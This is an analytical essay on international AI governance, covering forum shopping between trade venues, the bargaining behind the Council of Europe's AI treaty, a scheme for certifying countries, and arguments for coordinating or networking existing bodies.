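Suppose a country wants to challenge a neighbour's shipyard subsidies. If ten other countries do the same as the neighbour, a WTO ruling would help it challenge them too. But if the country also subsidises its own shipyards, that ruling would help any WTO member bring a case against it, while a regional ruling would help only its regional partners. The country may choose the regional tribunal even if it has a better chance of winning at the WTO, or decide that having no ruling is safer.

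Busch examines two North American disputes. Mexico challenged American tariffs on brooms before a panel under NAFTA, the regional trade agreement at the time, and the United States challenged Canada's treatment of foreign magazines at the WTO. The magazine case also fits the simpler explanation, since NAFTA had an exception that let Canada protect its cultural industries and the WTO agreements did not.

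A central body can still affect where governments take their disputes. Davis (2009) argues in *Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy* that because WTO rules restrict coercion outside the organisation, the most difficult issues tend to end up at the WTO, while governments settle easier ones between themselves. An AI body with its own court might attract the hardest disputes in the same way. But a government that enforces its AI laws loosely would hesitate to ask that court to condemn another country for doing the same.

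Even the WTO, the standard example of centralised governance, depends on its largest members, and it has become more fragmented without any government leaving. Its appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. A country that loses a case can now avoid a final ruling by appealing to a body that can't hear it. In 2020 the EU, China and others set up a substitute appeals procedure that applies only among themselves.

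### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe's convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, shows how governments bargain over AI rules within a single negotiation. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reconstructs the talks from documents and interviews with seven people, most of them participants. The Council's 46 members had votes, and the United States, Canada and Japan took part as non-voting observers, but the United States and the European Commission dominated the talks.

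The Commission held up the negotiations until EU governments gave it a mandate in November 2022, because it didn't want the treaty to conflict with the AI Act, which was still a draft. Serious bargaining began in spring 2023. The hardest question was whether the treaty should cover private companies. The Commission wanted it to cover them by default and let a government exempt its own companies (an "opt-out"). The United States wanted companies excluded unless a government chose to include them (an "opt-in"). The US said from the start that it could accept binding rules only on public bodies and companies working for them.

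In January 2024 the talks reached a stalemate. According to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. Of the five, only Britain belonged to the Council of Europe and had a vote.

The opt-in side mostly won. Every party must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a party can apply the same obligations or take "other appropriate measures". "Opt-in" is therefore slightly misleading, because a party must still address the risks these companies create and declare how it will do so.

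Three declarations in Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a Dutch government record of the treaty, show how differently governments can apply it to private companies. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them. The EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine promises other appropriate measures without specifying any. A company that uses AI to screen job applicants could therefore have the treaty's full duties in Norway and much lighter ones in Ukraine, even if both governments comply with the treaty. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, called the separate treatment of companies a "significant loophole" and urged the Council's members to apply the treaty to them in full.

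Companies had little reason to lobby hard, because American ones expected no new regulation from the treaty and European ones would have to follow the AI Act anyway. Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among those that sent representatives, but private-sector attendance fell sharply after the July 2023 draft. Campaign groups wanted to change the text, but governments kept them out of the drafting group and classified its documents.

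### Why the others gave way

The United States could get this concession because it could stay out, and little in Hoxtell's account suggests that the country needed another venue. American negotiators said they could sign only with an opt-in. Congress was still debating whether to regulate AI, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied mostly to federal agencies. The negotiators would have faced the same limits in the UN or in a new world AI organisation.

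Other venues may still have made it easier to refuse. The United States, Canada, Japan and Britain were also writing the G7's voluntary code for AI developers in 2023, so they could have stayed out of the treaty and pointed to the code when critics asked what they were doing about companies. But they could have refused even without the code, since no country is bound by a treaty it hasn't joined.

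Germany, France, Spain and several other EU countries, on the other side, also had little to lose from the concession, because the AI Act would regulate companies in the EU whatever the treaty required. They thought wide participation mattered more than an ambitious text. The concession mainly affected people in countries without such a law.

The roles were reversed on national security. The United States wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, couldn't join without accepting limits on their security services. EU governments refused. They had just excluded national security from the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to negotiate on it. The United States gave way, so each side obtained an exemption where its own law or politics made compromise difficult.

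The United States got most of what it wanted on companies without having a vote. In a single world body, it would have had a vote and could still have stayed out. To get a stricter treaty, the other governments would have needed some benefit to withhold from a country that refused to join.

They have received little for the concession so far. The United States signed in September 2024, but Hoxtell thinks the Trump administration is highly unlikely to ratify. By late October 2026, Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories, including the EU, which had signed on behalf of its 27 members. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, in May. It takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. The EU isn't a member, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from countries that are.

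One advantage of ratifying early is that the first parties set the procedures of the treaty's supervisory conference, including how much governments have to disclose about their compliance. If some important states ratify, others may follow to influence those decisions. The first parties could set demanding reporting requirements, but that might discourage others from joining.

Forum shopping could also occur after the treaty is finished. According to Hoxtell, the Council of Europe's earlier convention on cybercrime showed that a strong regional treaty can lead its opponents to start a weaker process at the UN. Roberts and colleagues add that some states refused to join that convention because they had no part in drafting it, and asked for a UN process that would represent them better. A single body would have removed the choice between the two processes, but it would also have had to include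 the governments that opposed the stricter text in its negotiations from the start.

### Maas's later work on the question

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) left open whether AI governance should be centralised. Maas returned to the question with Villalobos in *International AI Institutions* (2023), which collected 49 proposals for new AI bodies and sorted them by purpose, from building scientific consensus to enforcing restrictions and sharing benefits. They thought new institutions might be better suited to the novelty and stakes of advanced AI, but warned that governments increasingly prefer to extend existing rules or adapt existing organisations. Proposals that copy organisations founded decades ago may underestimate how much has changed since.

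They left open whether to have one tightly centralised institution or a looser arrangement in which one or more new bodies steer the work of many others, and whether such bodies should decide by consensus or by majority. Governments have since founded more new bodies than their warning would suggest, including the UN's scientific panel and WAICO, but none of these has authority over the rest. *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026) still describes a variety of new, partly overlapping arrangements.

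Maas's book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025) treats institutional design as part of a larger problem. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Maas argues that governance has to adapt to changes in AI systems and their uses, in international law and in the regime complex, and that many current approaches are too static. Beatriz Rayón-Viña writes in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas’ Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2026) that the institutional landscape he describes is polycentric and fragmented, without one large governing body. The book puts more weight on adaptation than the 2020 papers did, although those papers had already raised the concern that a central body would be slow and brittle.

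In *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, Maas lists questions that face the field, including how best to manage "interactions, redundancies and conflicts" between institutions. He jokes that his book resolves all of them, but nobody has settled these questions.

### Certifying countries

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a way to make staying out expensive in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify countries, instead of individual companies or models:

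1. Governments agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI.
2. The organisation checks whether each country has adopted and enforces the standards, and certifies those that do.
3. Certified countries ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified countries, or that companies made with its help. They can also refuse to sell those countries AI chips and other inputs.
4. Companies in uncertified countries lose foreign customers, which gives their governments a reason to qualify.

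Civil aviation works partly like this. A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits how well countries supervise their airlines. The United States also does its own checks, and airlines from a country that fails them can't open new routes to the United States.

The scheme would deal with arbitrage more directly than most international bodies could. In the earlier example, a company saved €18 million a year by moving if the law covered only models built in its home country. It would have no reason to move to an uncertified country if it lost at least that much in sales to certified countries.

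The pressure on a government to join depends on how many others have joined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of six countries sells €1 billion of AI products a year to each of the other five. Meeting the standards would cost five of them €1.5 billion a year each, and it would cost the sixth, where most of the leading developers are based, €6 billion a year.

| Certified countries | Yearly sales an outsider loses | Would one of the first five join? | Would the sixth join? |
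|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1 billion | No | No |
| 2 | €2 billion | Yes | No |
| 5 | €5 billion | All five are in | No |

Two founders would be enough to bring in three more. But the trade between the founders wouldn't cover their costs, so they would need some other reason to join, such as concern about safety. The country that matters most would stay out even after all the others joined. The others could put more pressure on it by also withholding things it needs, but that would work badly against a country that makes most of those things itself.

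Enforcement would be difficult. A customs officer can't see whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car, and software doesn't pass through customs. An import ban based on how a product was made would probably also lead to a WTO dispute. Poor countries might lose exports because they couldn't afford the required regulators, even if their companies built hardly any AI.

Forum shopping could also return. Uncertified countries could set up their own organisation with easier standards and accept each other's certificates. If the group were large enough, its members could do without the stricter countries' markets. The scheme therefore needs a broad founding coalition, preferably including both the United States and China, but a coalition that strong could also create an ordinary treaty.

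### Better coordination between existing bodies

Roberts and colleagues think governments should strengthen the existing regime complex before adding to it. They call it weak because most of its bodies work separately. The bodies would strengthen it by agreeing on common goals, sharing information, forming partnerships and creating ways to settle conflicts between them. New institutions could fill remaining gaps, but each would risk dividing authority further.

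Their first priority is an expert body whose findings would give the others common goals. They would have liked the UN to provide it but doubted that governments would agree. As a stopgap, they suggested the OECD, which could publish indicators of good governance, rank countries on the economic impact of AI, and recommend ways to reduce specific risks. Governments could then compare themselves with others, and campaigners could use the results to pressure them.

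Many countries regard the OECD as a club they don't belong to, so Roberts and colleagues proposed that the G20 give it specific tasks, as it had done with international tax. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed through that arrangement on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinational companies. If a country taxes a company's profits at less than this, others can collect the difference, so the company gains less from moving its profits there. This remedy for arbitrage didn't require a world tax organisation. But a powerful country again got an exemption without turning to another forum. In June 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American-owned groups from the main rules, after the United States had threatened retaliatory taxes.

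Governments have carried out part of the programme since 2024. They merged the Global Partnership on AI with the OECD's work and created the UN's scientific panel, which Roberts and colleagues had considered unlikely. The Council of Europe also offers HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing how an AI system affects people's rights, which any country can use without signing the treaty. People from 30 countries attended a training session in June 2025. A shared method can help regulators recognise each other's assessments, but they may still reach different decisions.

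There is still no procedure for settling contradictions between the bodies, so if the OECD recommended one limit and WAICO a looser one, nobody would have the authority to decide which applied. Roberts and colleagues accept that in a decentralised system states and companies may avoid responsibility or break their promises, as some have with climate pledges. They still think such a system is more likely to succeed than a search for one grand bargain. Climate negotiators spent decades on such a search before the failed Copenhagen summit of 2009, and afterwards relied more on action by individual countries, cities and companies.

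The Carnegie Endowment also favours a regime complex, but warns that rivalry between major powers can divide such a complex, as it has over the governance of cyberspace. It recommends that governments agree on shared principles early and include their rivals where they can, as Britain did when it invited China to its 2023 safety summit.

Both suggestions have limits. The principles that governments already share are vague enough to fit almost any policy, and China founded WAICO even though it had seats in other forums. Inclusion may do more for smaller states that have no seat elsewhere.

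### A network instead of a hierarchy

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) go further in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, seeing the number of bodies as an advantage. They compare AI governance to the internet, where information can take another route if one connection fails. If talks stall in one body, governments can make progress in another. Duplication also creates useful "natural experiments" in which some approaches succeed and others fail. Governments can build agreement outwards from a small group, which for military AI would have to start with the United States and China.

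Campaigners against landmines failed in one forum but got a treaty in another. A government that wants to prevent a rule can also take advantage of having several forums, and may prefer one that achieves little. Trying different approaches in different forums is useful only if someone compares the results and governments then give up the approaches that failed. So far, researchers have mostly compared what AI rules contain, and have much less evidence on which rules reduce harm.

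Kerry and colleagues also use the internet as a model for governing without a central authority. Organisations of engineers, companies and other users maintain its technical rules with limited government involvement. ICANN, for instance, manages domain names and answers to the internet's "stakeholders" rather than to a government. Kerry and colleagues concede that AI raises many more questions of public policy, and that the internet's open design helped harmful content spread and left security weaknesses that engineers had to fix later.

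The technical rules of the internet also need little enforcement, because a computer that doesn't follow them can't exchange data with the others. Everyone has a reason to comply, and agreeing on the same rule matters more than which rule it is. Formats for sharing test results or reporting AI incidents could spread the same way. Safety rules are different, because a developer that skips safety tests still has a working AI model and can sell it sooner.
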